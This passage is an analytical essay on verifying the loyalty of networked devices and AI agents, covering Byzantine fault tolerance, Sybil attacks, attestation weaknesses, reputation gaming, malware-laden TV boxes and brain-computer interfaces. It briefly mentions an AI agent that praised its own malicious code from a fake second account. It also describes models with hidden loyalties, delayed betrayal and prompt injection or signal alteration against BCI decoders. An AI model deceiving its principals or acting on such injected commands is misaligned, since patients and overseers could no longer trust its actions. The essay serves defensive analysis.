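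Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. All three lieutenants are loyal, so they pass on their orders honestly. Each ends up with two orders to attack and one to retreat, so they all attack. The commander can influence which order they follow, but he can't make them follow different ones.

In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals:

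*n ≥ 3m + 1*

The proof that fewer generals aren't enough relies on the three-general case. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors among them. Three generals could then use the same procedure, with each playing two of the six parts. If one of the three were a traitor, he would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two.

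The number of messages rises quickly, because each extra traitor requires another round in which everyone reports what everyone else reported. The last round takes 6 messages for one traitor among four generals, 120 for two among seven, and 3,024 for three among ten.

### Signed orders

A lieutenant in these examples can misreport the commander's order because the order carries no proof that it came from the commander. Three generals can cope with one traitor if they use unforgeable signatures on their orders.

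A traitorous lieutenant who received "attack" can no longer claim that the commander said "retreat", because he would need the commander's signature on that order. A traitorous commander can still sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, but when the lieutenants exchange orders, each will have both. They then know that the commander is a traitor, because only he could have signed both orders, and they can apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating if the orders conflict.

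With signed messages, the loyal generals can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they exchange enough rounds of messages for that number. But traitors who control every route between two loyal generals can still block their messages and prevent them from agreeing.

### Agreement without identification

Without signatures, the procedure tolerates traitors but doesn't identify them. A lieutenant who receives two "attack" messages and one "retreat" message knows that he should attack, but not whether the lieutenant who reported "retreat" lied or the commander really sent him that order. The procedure also doesn't distinguish between a device that a criminal controls, one whose maker designed it to deceive, and one with a faulty clock. This suits a dispenser that only has to decide about tonight's dose, but it doesn't help the patient choose which device to replace.

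Signatures identify a disloyal device only if it signs conflicting messages. If a wristband signs the same false reading for every other device, all the loyal devices will agree to use that reading. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure guarantees only that computers use the same input, not that the input is correct.

For important inputs, a network can use several sensors, and its devices can share all the readings and act on the majority or the middle value. This works only if enough of the sensors are right. If three of five sensors falsely report normal breathing, a simple vote will favour the false reading even if every message carries a valid signature.

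Someone has to decide in advance how many disloyal members the network should survive. A network of seven devices that exchange unsigned messages can cope with two. If a third becomes disloyal, the guarantee no longer holds, and the loyal devices may have no way to notice.

### One party posing as many

The limit on traitors is useless if one party can join the network under as many identities as it likes. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The AI agent that praised its own malicious code from a second account did the same thing on a small scale.

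By the 3*m* + 1 rule, a network with 1,000 loyal devices can tolerate at most 499 traitors. An attacker therefore needs 500 false members to break the guarantee and 1,001 to win a simple vote. One laptop could run all of them. Requiring signed messages doesn't prevent this, because the laptop can generate a separate key for each false member.

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2002 that such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Personhood credentials apply this idea to people. For devices, a manufacturer could build a unique secret key into each chip and publish a list of the matching public keys. An attacker would then have to buy 500 devices, steal 500 keys, or get help from the manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could add keys for nonexistent devices to its list.

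A network could instead accept only one member from each home internet connection. But an attacker can rent other people's connections through residential proxies, which pass traffic through a home or small business so that it seems to come from there. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes how criminals use them to hide their identities and locations. An attacker who rented enough of them could probably pose as several hundred households without much difficulty.

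### Many copies of one model

Even if every member is a real device, the devices may not be independent. Schneier (2024), in *AI Needs to Be Both Trusted and Trustworthy*, expects AI to control many devices remotely, with one central system driving a fleet of cars, for example. He compares this to an industry in which all the lawyers work for the same agency.

As a simple example, suppose each AI model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes any device running it disloyal. The table gives the chance that a network has more disloyal devices than it can tolerate, both when each device runs a separately developed model and when all of them run the same one.

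| Devices | Disloyal devices tolerated | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

Adding devices makes the network much safer if their models are independent, but makes no difference if they all share one model, because then either every device has the flaw or none does. Under the 3*m* + 1 rule, a network with one shared model counts as a single member, however many devices it has.

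The last column is too pessimistic for flaws that depend on unusual inputs. If a hidden instruction reaches only the wristband, the copy of the model in the bedside monitor will keep working normally. But an attacker who knows all the devices run the same model can send the instruction to each one.

Using different companies' models reduces this risk, as it does when a pharmacy chain checks an order with several models. A simple timer that physically blocks a second dose for four hours may help more, because it can't read and so no hidden message can make it open early. It would be more useful to the patient's network than a fifth copy of the same model.

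### Checking a device's software

Attestation, in which a device provides signed evidence of the software it is running, can make it harder for a tampered device to join a network. Designs vary, but the process usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the device's chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the device starts, the chip measures each piece of software before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters even one character.
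3. The chip combines each new measurement with the earlier ones, using *M′ = H(M, s)*. Here *M* is the running total, *s* is the next piece of software and *H* is the hash calculation. Software that loads later can add to the total but can't restore an earlier value.
4. A verifier sends the device a random number. The chip signs this number together with the total, which prevents the device from reusing an old answer.
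5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the total with a reference value for software that it has approved.

If everything matches and the chip is sound, the verifier knows which software the device started with. If a researcher has examined one dispenser closely, a pharmacy can use attestation to confirm that a thousand others started with the same software, so her findings apply to them too. Attestation can also reveal that an intruder has replaced the software on one of them.

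Attestation doesn't show what the software is for. If the maker wrote the dispenser's software to favour a drug seller, the reference value will match that software, so every dispenser will pass. Similarly, a hash of an AI model's weights can prove that the model is the one the developer released, but it can't show whether the developer or a dishonest employee trained it to have a secret loyalty.

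A measurement at start-up won't reveal a later prompt injection, which changes neither an AI agent's software nor its weights. A verifier could ask for frequent measurements that include the agent's stored memory, but that memory changes with every conversation, so the verifier would have no fixed reference value to compare it with.

### When the chip itself fails

Attestation also relies on the chip keeping its key secret. In October 2025, university researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas that Intel and AMD build into server processors. They had physical access to a server and used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe data passing between the processor and its memory. From this data they extracted secret keys, including one that Intel processors use for attestation.

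Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that approved software is running. If verifiers don't notice that many reports come from the same key, its holder can also make one computer pose as many, which makes the Sybil attack possible again. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that could let whoever controls a server take over a protected system running on it. A measurement taken before the takeover would still look correct.

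These attacks require physical access to the server or control of it, so a stranger can't simply carry them out over the internet. Intel and AMD don't claim that their protections stop physical attacks like TEE.fail. But people often want attestation because they don't trust whoever has the machine. If a patient's AI agent runs in a company's data centre, the company's staff have the access these attacks require.

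### Reputation scores

Devices can also judge one another by their past reports. One common method gives each device the score

*score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)*

where *g* is the number of its reports that proved correct and *b* is the number that proved false. A new device starts at 0.5, and its score rises towards 1 as it makes correct reports. Suppose a network accepts reports without further checks from any device that scores at least 0.9, and a disloyal wristband behaves perfectly until it has made 98 reports.

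| Correct reports | False reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 98 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 98 | 11 | 0.89 |

Because of its good record, the wristband can make eleven false reports before the network stops trusting it. Its score is still 0.90 when it sends the eleventh. This is the familiar problem of an agent that waits to betray, made harder because the network publishes exactly how long the agent has to wait.

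Counting each false report ten times would bring the disloyal wristband's score below 0.9 after its second one. However, a loyal wristband that makes honest mistakes 2% of the time would eventually settle at about 0.83, so the network would exclude it too. Counting only the last 20 reports would also catch the disloyal wristband after two false reports, but it could then regain its full score with 20 correct reports and start sending false ones again.

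No such adjustment prevents a device with a high score from sending a false report. If one report of normal breathing is enough to release a dangerous dose, a single false report from the wristband could harm the patient. Limiting what any one report can do is therefore at least as important as choosing the right formula.

The scores also depend on a way, outside the formula, to tell which reports were false. If the other devices decide by voting, a Sybil attacker can create fake members that confirm one another's reports. A device with a bad score may be able to leave and return under a new name with a score of 0.5. Starting new members at zero would discourage this, but it would make loyal newcomers less useful at first.

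Reputation works best against devices that are often wrong and can't easily change their identity. These include many broken sensors and careless attackers. Reputation is a poor defence against a manufacturer that can make its device behave well for as long as it likes.

### Television boxes sold with malware

In November 2026, Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled a network of more than 1.3 million television boxes that secretly served criminals. The boxes ran a version of Google's Android operating system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes how the boxes carried out advertising fraud, downloaded more malware and rented out their owners' internet connections.

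Google tests Android devices before it certifies them. The manufacturer, Videostrong, got past these tests by disguising its software and loading the malicious part only after the box first started up.

Investigators found the malware, the servers that controlled it and the ways criminals used it. Google Threat Intelligence Group infers, "with high confidence", that Videostrong planted it on purpose. The malware was built into many models and brands over several years and had its own dedicated servers, so Google doubts that a rogue employee or an oversight could explain it. This inference seems reasonable, although Google has an interest in blaming a deceptive manufacturer for malware that its own tests missed.

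An owner who bought TV boxes from three brands to avoid relying on one company could still have ended up with the same malware on all three. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that investigators also found this malware in karaoke machines and remote healthcare devices.

BADBOX, a separate family of malware, has spread in a similar way. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warned that criminals were loading it onto some products before sale. According to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026), the 2025 version reached more than 10 million devices. The latest version plays video advertisements in a hidden window and reports them as if they had run in well-known streaming apps.

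It also enrols boxes in eleven proxy networks, one of which reports about 200,000 connections. Someone with access to a network of that size could easily evade a rule of one member per household.

Researchers at the security company HUMAN linked this version to a Chinese manufacturer, TXCZ. Some of the malware checks for features specific to TXCZ's devices before it runs, and TXCZ's own software comes preinstalled on them with extensive permissions. This is good evidence of a connection but weaker evidence about who at the company knew. The researchers advise people to buy familiar brands and check that Google has certified the device. This advice should help, since the original BADBOX targeted uncertified devices, but it would not have protected people who bought a certified box from Videostrong.

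Outsiders can also make a device disloyal after it leaves the factory. Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026) describes malware that had infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android television boxes. Its operators used residential proxies to enter home networks and then infected other poorly protected devices there. One disloyal box can therefore expose devices that the owner thought were safe behind the router.

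The owner would see much the same strange traffic whether the manufacturer had installed the malware or a criminal had added it later, and she should disconnect the box either way. Who installed it matters more to a shop deciding whether to keep buying from that manufacturer.

### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could update its bus over the mobile network, while VDL couldn't update its bus remotely.

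The mobile connection gave access to the Yutong bus's battery and power controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter also found that the cameras weren't connected to the internet, so they couldn't send pictures.

Thubron notes in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down remotely* that Ruter didn't report any evidence that Yutong had tried to control a bus. Ruter's test showed what Yutong could do, but didn't directly measure its loyalty. A post on X that Thubron reproduces claimed that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses, but Ruter's published findings don't support this.

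The test also doesn't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because it compared a new bus with an older one. The Danish transport company Movia said any electric bus with online access could in principle be switched off remotely. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that Yutong has called remote intervention technically impossible. Yutong's claim is hard to reconcile with Ruter's findings, unless the company was talking about different buses or meant something narrower by "intervention".

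Later reviews relied more on documents and assurances. The consultancy EY reviewed the buses' cybersecurity for Movia in 2026 and found that Yutong's documents on software updates met every requirement. According to EconoTimes, EY used questionnaires and documents and didn't test the buses. A dishonest manufacturer could give the same answers as an honest one, so this review is much weaker evidence about hidden access than Ruter's test.

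In England, where Yutong made about 600 of the buses in service, the government judged the risk to be under control. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the government's reasons, one of which is that mechanics update these buses in a workshop instead of remotely. That makes a sudden remote change less likely, but the mechanics would still be installing software that Yutong wrote.

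Buying only from trusted countries would be expensive. Movia estimated that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future contracts would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. Buying European would also replace one manufacturer's remote access with another's, unless the contract prohibited it.

Ruter chose to limit what Yutong could do. The bus had only one connection between the outside world and its critical systems, so engineers could easily isolate the bus. They could also delay updates and inspect them before they reached it. Inspection might miss a well-hidden function, and delay could hold back an urgent security fix. But the operator can cut the connection without first proving that Yutong is disloyal. Ruter expects isolating buses to become harder as manufacturers add driver assistance and link more of a bus's systems together.

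## What changes when an agent is connected to a brain?

A bus operator that distrusts a manufacturer can cut the bus's connection to it. A paralysed patient who orders her medicine through a brain-computer interface (BCI) can't disconnect it so easily, because she may need it to tell anyone that something is wrong. A carer or an AI agent is given an instruction to act on, but a BCI first has to work out what the instruction was. If the pharmacy receives an order for a double dose, the patient herself may not be sure whether she gave it.

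### From brain signal to command

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, used a simple BCI that moves a cursor left or right. It works like this:

1. The user imagines clasping her left or right hand. This weakens certain rhythms on the opposite side of her brain.
2. Electrodes on her scalp record the voltage, and software keeps only the part that rises and falls between 8 and 30 times a second.
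3. The software combines the electrodes into four weighted sums and measures how strong each has been over the last second. This gives a list of four numbers, *f*.
4. A decoder computes *v = w · f + b*. If *v* is positive the cursor moves one way, and if it is negative the other way. The larger *v* is, the faster the cursor moves.

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from a training session in which the user imagines each movement a few dozen times. After training, the decoder in these experiments pointed in the right direction about 80% of the time. It had no output for "neither", so if the user had started thinking about something unrelated, it would still have produced a value for *v*, and the cursor would have moved.

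Surgeons can also implant electrodes, which pick up clearer signals. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a man who had 96 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. A decoder selected one of four hand movements, and a sleeve on his paralysed arm stimulated the muscles to carry it out.

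### When AI fills in the intention

Signals from the scalp are noisy, so engineers add other clues about what the user wants. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that combines a scalp recording with a camera. An AI program watches the table, infers which block the user is trying to move, and helps a robotic arm move it. One of the four people who tried the system was paralysed from the waist down. He moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI's help and couldn't complete the task without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the AI made him 3.9 times as fast at hitting targets with a cursor, compared with 2.1 times for the participants without paralysis.

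Once a system knows the goal of a movement, the rest is fairly predictable. An expert told Science Media Centre España that identifying the goal is the hard part. A system can infer the goal by combining the brain signal with what people usually want in the same situation, using the same rule for updating odds that applies to a carer's clean record. Suppose the patient wants a glass of water, and her brain signal is 1.5 times as likely if she wants water as if she wants a painkiller. But her next tablet is due, so the assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the painkiller. The combined odds are 4 to 1.5, or about a 73% chance that she wants the painkiller, so the assistant orders it even though her brain signal favoured water.

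If those starting odds are accurate, the assistant will be right more often than the brain signal alone. But a maker that earns a commission on painkillers could set them at 8 to 1 instead. The patient would find this hard to notice, because the device's output would usually seem to match what she wanted.

Designers can choose how much of a task to leave to the user. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen robot system with three settings, from assisted steering to full automation. They did this partly because highly automated systems can leave users feeling less empowered. Users may also lose control of devices that turn brain signals into speech, and *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* lists predictive language models among the possible causes. One remedy is to require a signal from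 the user before the device speaks, but this may make conversation slower and less fluent.

Bradford Smith, who has the motor neurone disease ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He uses it to move a cursor, and has used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on Musk's social network X. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Smith also admitted that some ideas weren't his. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the AI suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose it.

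Smith makes a real decision when he chooses a reply from a list, and many people sign letters that an assistant wrote. The difference is that Smith's readers have few other ways to find out what he thinks. Tangermann asks whether Musk could be influencing the answers, since Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the platform. There is no evidence that he has, but it would be hard to tell from the replies.

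### Does the user know which acts are hers?

One could ask the patient whether she placed the order. Evans and colleagues tested how well people can answer such questions. They told 15 healthy volunteers which hand to imagine clasping, secretly interfered with the cursor on many trials, and asked each time whether the volunteer had felt in control of it.

| What the cursor did | Felt in control |
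|---|---|
| Followed the decoder immediately | 84% |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved the opposite way | 20% to 34% |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The volunteers' answers depended mainly on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction they had been told to aim for. When a randomly moving cursor happened to go that way, they tended to feel that they had moved it. The accuracy of the decoder explained almost none of the variation in their answers, and their brain signals were about equally good in all of these conditions.

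By these figures, users are only about 2.2 times as likely to answer "yes" after a movement they controlled as after a random one. Individuals also varied widely in how often they claimed control of the random cursor. These volunteers were new to BCIs, and Evans and colleagues suggest that practised users might rely more on internal signals. A patient would also notice an order she didn't want, but she would be much less likely to notice one that gave her what she wanted for someone else's reasons, such as an order for the right tablets from a pharmacy that someone else preferred.

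Errors in the user's favor can even strengthen the feeling of control. *Mine Works Better* reviews experiments in which researchers made a BCI appear to succeed when the user's signals had failed. In one, people controlled a robot with an 80% success rate and rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. Adding fake successes to bring the rate to 90% raised the rating to 4.6.

Something similar happens without a BCI. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes research finding that when people control the goal of an action, their control over the details has no influence on whether the action feels like theirs. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense*, cite studies in which electrical muscle stimulation made people push a button sooner than they otherwise would have, but they still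 felt they had done it themselves. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) point out in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* that an action carried out by a machine lacks the sensations of a moving body. BCI users therefore have even less information for judging whether an action was their own.

Whether people feel that they generated a movement can depend on their brain activity beforehand as well as on what they see. Bertoni and colleagues sometimes made their paralysed participant's hand do the opposite of what the decoder had chosen, or showed him a virtual hand doing the opposite. He nearly always said that he had generated the movement when both the real and the virtual hand did what he intended, and nearly always said that he hadn't when both did the opposite. When the two hands conflicted, his answer depended partly on the timing of a slow rhythm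 in his brain about a quarter of a second before the movement began. The researchers found a related pattern in healthy volunteers.

This rhythm predicted whether the participant *felt* responsible, in trials where the device had done half of what he intended and half of the opposite. If it were used as a signature to show which commands are really the user's, it would be wrong whenever that feeling was wrong.

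### Two decoders that agree

Engineers could check the signal instead of the user's feelings. An obvious safeguard is to have two different decoders read the signal, and to act only if they agree. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) examines whether their agreement can establish what the user intended when a BCI gives commands to an AI agent.

The study used 5,400 stored recordings from 60 people who had clenched their left or right fist or imagined doing so. Each recording stood for one of two possible commands, moving a cursor left or right. Two decoders read the unaltered recordings with 78% and 79% accuracy and disagreed about 17% of the time. Tai then altered recordings to make them produce the opposite command, and both decoders read the false command in every case. In a separate test using only recordings that both decoders had originally read correctly, the alterations again succeeded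 in all 800 cases.

Tai also derives a formula for the risk that remains when an agent requires two decoders to agree. With simpler letters than the paper's, it is

*risk = p · c · e*

Here *p* is the chance that an attack makes the first decoder report the attacker's command, *c* is the chance that the second decoder then reports it too, and *e* is the chance that the agent carries out the command without further confirmation.

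Suppose an attack fools each decoder 30% of the time and the agent always acts when they agree, so *e* is 1. If the decoders fail independently, *c* is also 0.3 and the risk is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If whatever fools one always fools the other, *c* is 1 and the risk is 30%, the same as with one decoder. If no attack ever fools both, the risk is zero. Records of how often the decoders agree on ordinary signals can't distinguish these cases, because they don't cover attacks. In Tai's main experiment, *p*, *c* and *e* were all 1.

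Independence therefore matters as much among decoders as it does among human verifiers or connected devices. The two decoders had different designs, but they read the same signal, and whoever controls that signal can try to fool both. Training decoders to resist attack helped only partly. The best versions still let through 59% to 69% of altered commands from an attacker who knew how the decoders worked, and they blocked more than half of the genuine commands that a single decoder would have carried out.

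An attacker can also leave the brain signal alone and use prompt injection against the AI agent. A monitor that examines only the brain signal can't detect this. In Tai's test, the injected instructions succeeded every time until the system began checking provenance, a record of where each instruction came from, and never succeeded after that. Tai proves that an auditor who lacks certain records can't certify such a system as safe. For example, if the log omits the source of the instructions, a hijacked command and a genuine one can produce identical logs.

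### The price of confirmation

The remaining way to lower the risk is to reduce *e* by asking the user to confirm. In Tai's version, a third decoder must find the same command in a separate recording with enough confidence. Tai sets the confidence threshold by first running this decoder on recordings that should not confirm the command. With 399 such recordings and a target false acceptance rate of 5%, the threshold is the 380th lowest score. A new recording of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 20 in 400, or 5%.

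A stricter threshold stops more false commands but also more genuine ones:

| Target for false acceptances | Measured false acceptances | Genuine commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 33.5% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 45.2% |

The paper's abstract pairs zero false acceptances with 15% usefulness, but the detailed results show only 6% usefulness for that setting. There were no false acceptances in 800 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. A better decoder improved the bottom row to 9.8% and 46.8%, but making that decoder larger didn't help further.

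At the 1% setting, a confirmation is good evidence that a command is genuine, because it is nearly 40 times as likely to follow a genuine command as a false one. But the patient would need about seven attempts on average to get a command confirmed. If a false command also gets seven attempts, and they are independent, its chance of being confirmed rises from 0.4% to nearly 3%. At the 10% setting, she would need only about two attempts, but a false command would have a 22% chance of being confirmed in two attempts.

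All these figures assume that the attacker can't alter the confirmation recording. When Tai altered that recording too, false acceptances at the 5% setting rose from 5.3% to 99.8%. In practice, both recordings would probably pass through the same headset and software, so anyone who had taken over the device would control both. Pressing a button or blinking on request is a better way to confirm, but a patient who can't move at all may have only her brain signals, and she would depend most on the device.

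Tai ran the attacks on stored data, with full knowledge of the decoders, and many failed when the timing shifted slightly. Tai does not claim that anyone could carry them out on a person wearing a headset. The experiment also didn't measure consent, because the "confirmation" was only another recording of someone making or imagining a fist. The third decoder didn't check whose brain it was reading, so it couldn't have detected an impostor. Tai concludes that confirmation and similar safeguards reduce risk but "are not intent certificates". The formula supports this conclusion better than the experiment does, because it applies to any pair of decoders, while the 100% success rate may be specific to the decoders tested.

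### Could brain signals reveal loyalty?

If devices can read a command from the brain, an examiner could perhaps look for disloyalty there too. The best-developed method is the concealed-information test, which tests for recognition rather than lying. Suppose a thief took tablets from a biscuit tin, and only the thief and the family know they were there. An examiner shows the carer the words "drawer", "handbag", "biscuit tin", "wardrobe" and "shoebox", and measures her reaction to each. An innocent carer has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to "biscuit tin". Over three such questions about different details, her chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer every time is one in 125.

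Examiners can measure sweating or breathing, as a polygraph does, or record the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something significant. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites an analysis of many such tests, not specifically brain-based ones. The tests identified 83% of people who had the hidden knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those who didn't. A positive result is therefore about 21 times as likely for someone who knows the secret as for someone who doesn't, so the tests work much better than watching a person's face. Even so, in a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, a test this accurate would flag about eight spies and 400 loyal employees.

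People can learn to spoil the comparison by producing reactions to the innocent items. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* says that mental ways of doing this may be the most harmful, because examiners can't detect them. In two studies, they made sweating a less useful sign but didn't make breathing less useful. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the standard P300 test was also vulnerable, so researchers designed a version that makes cheating harder. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information*, instead told participants during the test how well they were hiding what they knew. Countermeasures weakened the brain's response to the secret but not its response to this feedback. A randomly chosen person with something to hide still got a more suspicious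 score than a randomly chosen person without about 86% of the time.

Brain scanning for lies has had a similar history. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to identify volunteers who were concealing information. They were 100% accurate at first, but accuracy fell to 33% after they taught the volunteers a simple countermeasure. In 2012 a US appeals court upheld the exclusion of fMRI evidence from the fraud trial of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who had passed two of three scans.

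The main problem is that recognition isn't the same as disloyalty, and better scanners wouldn't solve it. A spy and the colleague who wrote a stolen file would both recognise its name. The test is useful after a theft, when investigators know a detail that only the culprit should recognise. Screening usually has no such detail, because nobody knows yet what has been stolen. Deception isn't the same as disloyalty either, as the cases of the deceived engineer and the employee hiding an affair show.

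To build a detector for loyalty itself, researchers would need brain recordings from people already known to be loyal or disloyal. They would have to find many spies willing to be scanned, and those spies' brains might differ from other people's for unrelated reasons, such as the stress of prison. Current technology is also far from reading attitudes in general. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, note that a decoder trained on hours of one person's fMRI scans can only paraphrase the words she has in mind, and needs her cooperation.

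### Devices that change what the user wants

Some devices act on the brain as well as reading it. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver regular electrical pulses, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression who became desperately sad within seconds of stimulation at one site and said that she no longer wanted to live. She recovered less than 90 seconds after the doctors switched it off. In a case from 2014, a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for the music of Johnny Cash, which disappeared when his stimulator was off.

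Brain stimulation relieved the severe Parkinson's symptoms of a Dutch patient described in 2004, but it made him manic. Without it, he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors switched the device off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

Loyalty to a principal is hard to define if the agent can change what the principal wants. Suppose a stimulator made a patient more impulsive and her AI agent then ordered everything she asked for. An auditor who compared the orders with her wishes would conclude that the agent was obedient. The Dutch doctors solved this problem by consulting their patient while the device wasn't affecting him. A verifier could often do the same, but not with someone who needs the device to answer.

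These cases are real but may be unrepresentative. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that a large debate about stimulation and personality rested on very little direct evidence. Illness, changes in medication and the relief of recovering can also alter a person's behavior. The known effects are mostly broad changes in mood, energy and self-control. They don't suggest that anyone could use a stimulator to make a person loyal to a particular company or government.

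Researchers have partly answered the separate question of whether a stranger could take over a stimulator. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues examined the radio link between a widely used commercial neurostimulator and the device doctors use to program it. They found that the messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so the implant could not distinguish a doctor's command from an impostor's. They demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, not on patients. Signed commands would address this weakness, although doctors in an emergency may need access to an implant whose keys are in another hospital. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues had used the word "brainjacking" for the malicious control of such implants. They warned that an attacker might cause pain or alter emotions, which they inferred from known medical side effects and known security flaws, not from an actual attack.

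Devices that respond to the brain are now sold to consumers as well as used in medicine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands that monitor brain activity during sleep and play sounds intended to influence it. Sound influences the brain much less than an implanted electrode does, but the wearer is asleep and can't watch what the device is doing.

### A duty of loyalty for brain technology

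Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect many BCIs to rely on "brain foundation models", AI systems that learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings. They propose that such a model should be a fiduciary, like a doctor or lawyer, with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The duty of loyalty would require it to act entirely for the user's benefit. Their reason is that the user can't observe how the model interprets her signals, much as a patient can't judge most of a surgeon's decisions. They want designers to build in these duties through training and a "guardian model", supported by legislation, oversight bodies and changes in corporate governance.

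The comparison with doctors rightly shows the need for protection. But as with other AI assistants, the duty would in practice have to bind the company behind the model, and breaches would have to be detectable. A guardian model might help, but if it judges the main model's conduct from the same brain signals, an attack that fools one could fool both, as happened to Tai's decoders. A guardian trained by the same company could also share its hidden aims.

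Existing law mostly protects brain data instead of requiring loyalty. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover. Bhattacharjee and colleagues object that such data protection law does little about a device that nudges its user without her noticing. The device could comply with every rule on storage and consent and still favour its maker.

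UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Besides covering data, it treats the human mind as inviolable and warns against using neurotechnology to manipulate people or monitor employees' productivity. It also asks for explicit consent and advises against non-medical use on children. It isn't binding, so each government decides how to respond.

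### How much should a verifier see?

Verification and mental privacy conflict most sharply when the examiner wants to know about the person. An employer that scanned its staff for disloyalty would learn little about their loyalty, because spies are rare and some countermeasures easily defeat the scans, but it might collect a great deal about their health and emotions. Consent offers limited protection, because an employee who refuses may look as if she has something to hide. Even cheap equipment can reveal more than its user expects. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people pictures and numbers while they wore a consumer headset, and used the recordings to narrow down private facts such as their bank or month of birth, reducing the uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40%.

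The conflict is milder when the verifier is checking the device. Tai's audit log contains decoded commands, the sources of instructions and the results of confirmation, but no raw brain recordings. In one test, Tai had a language model choose the actions, and the model also received only decoded labels. An auditor could therefore check a good deal about how a BCI handles commands without seeing the user's brain signals.

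Even this log would contain intimate information. If the device accepts only 15% of genuine commands, the log will contain several failed attempts for every command that goes through, along with stray signals the patient never meant as commands. A record that she seemed to ask for a painkiller nine times on a bad night could mislead an insurer or a suspicious relative. She could keep the full log encrypted on her own device and release part of it only after a dispute. However, an intruder who controlled the device might alter the log unless she regularly sent a sealed copy elsewhere.

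The pharmacist can fill tonight's order safely by refusing to let any brain-controlled device change a dose and by calling the doctor, as she would for any other agent. This protects the patient from an overdose without anyone examining the patient's thoughts. But a patient who can communicate only through her BCI then can't get a larger dose on her own word, even when the request really is hers.

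## Is a human or an AI easier to verify?

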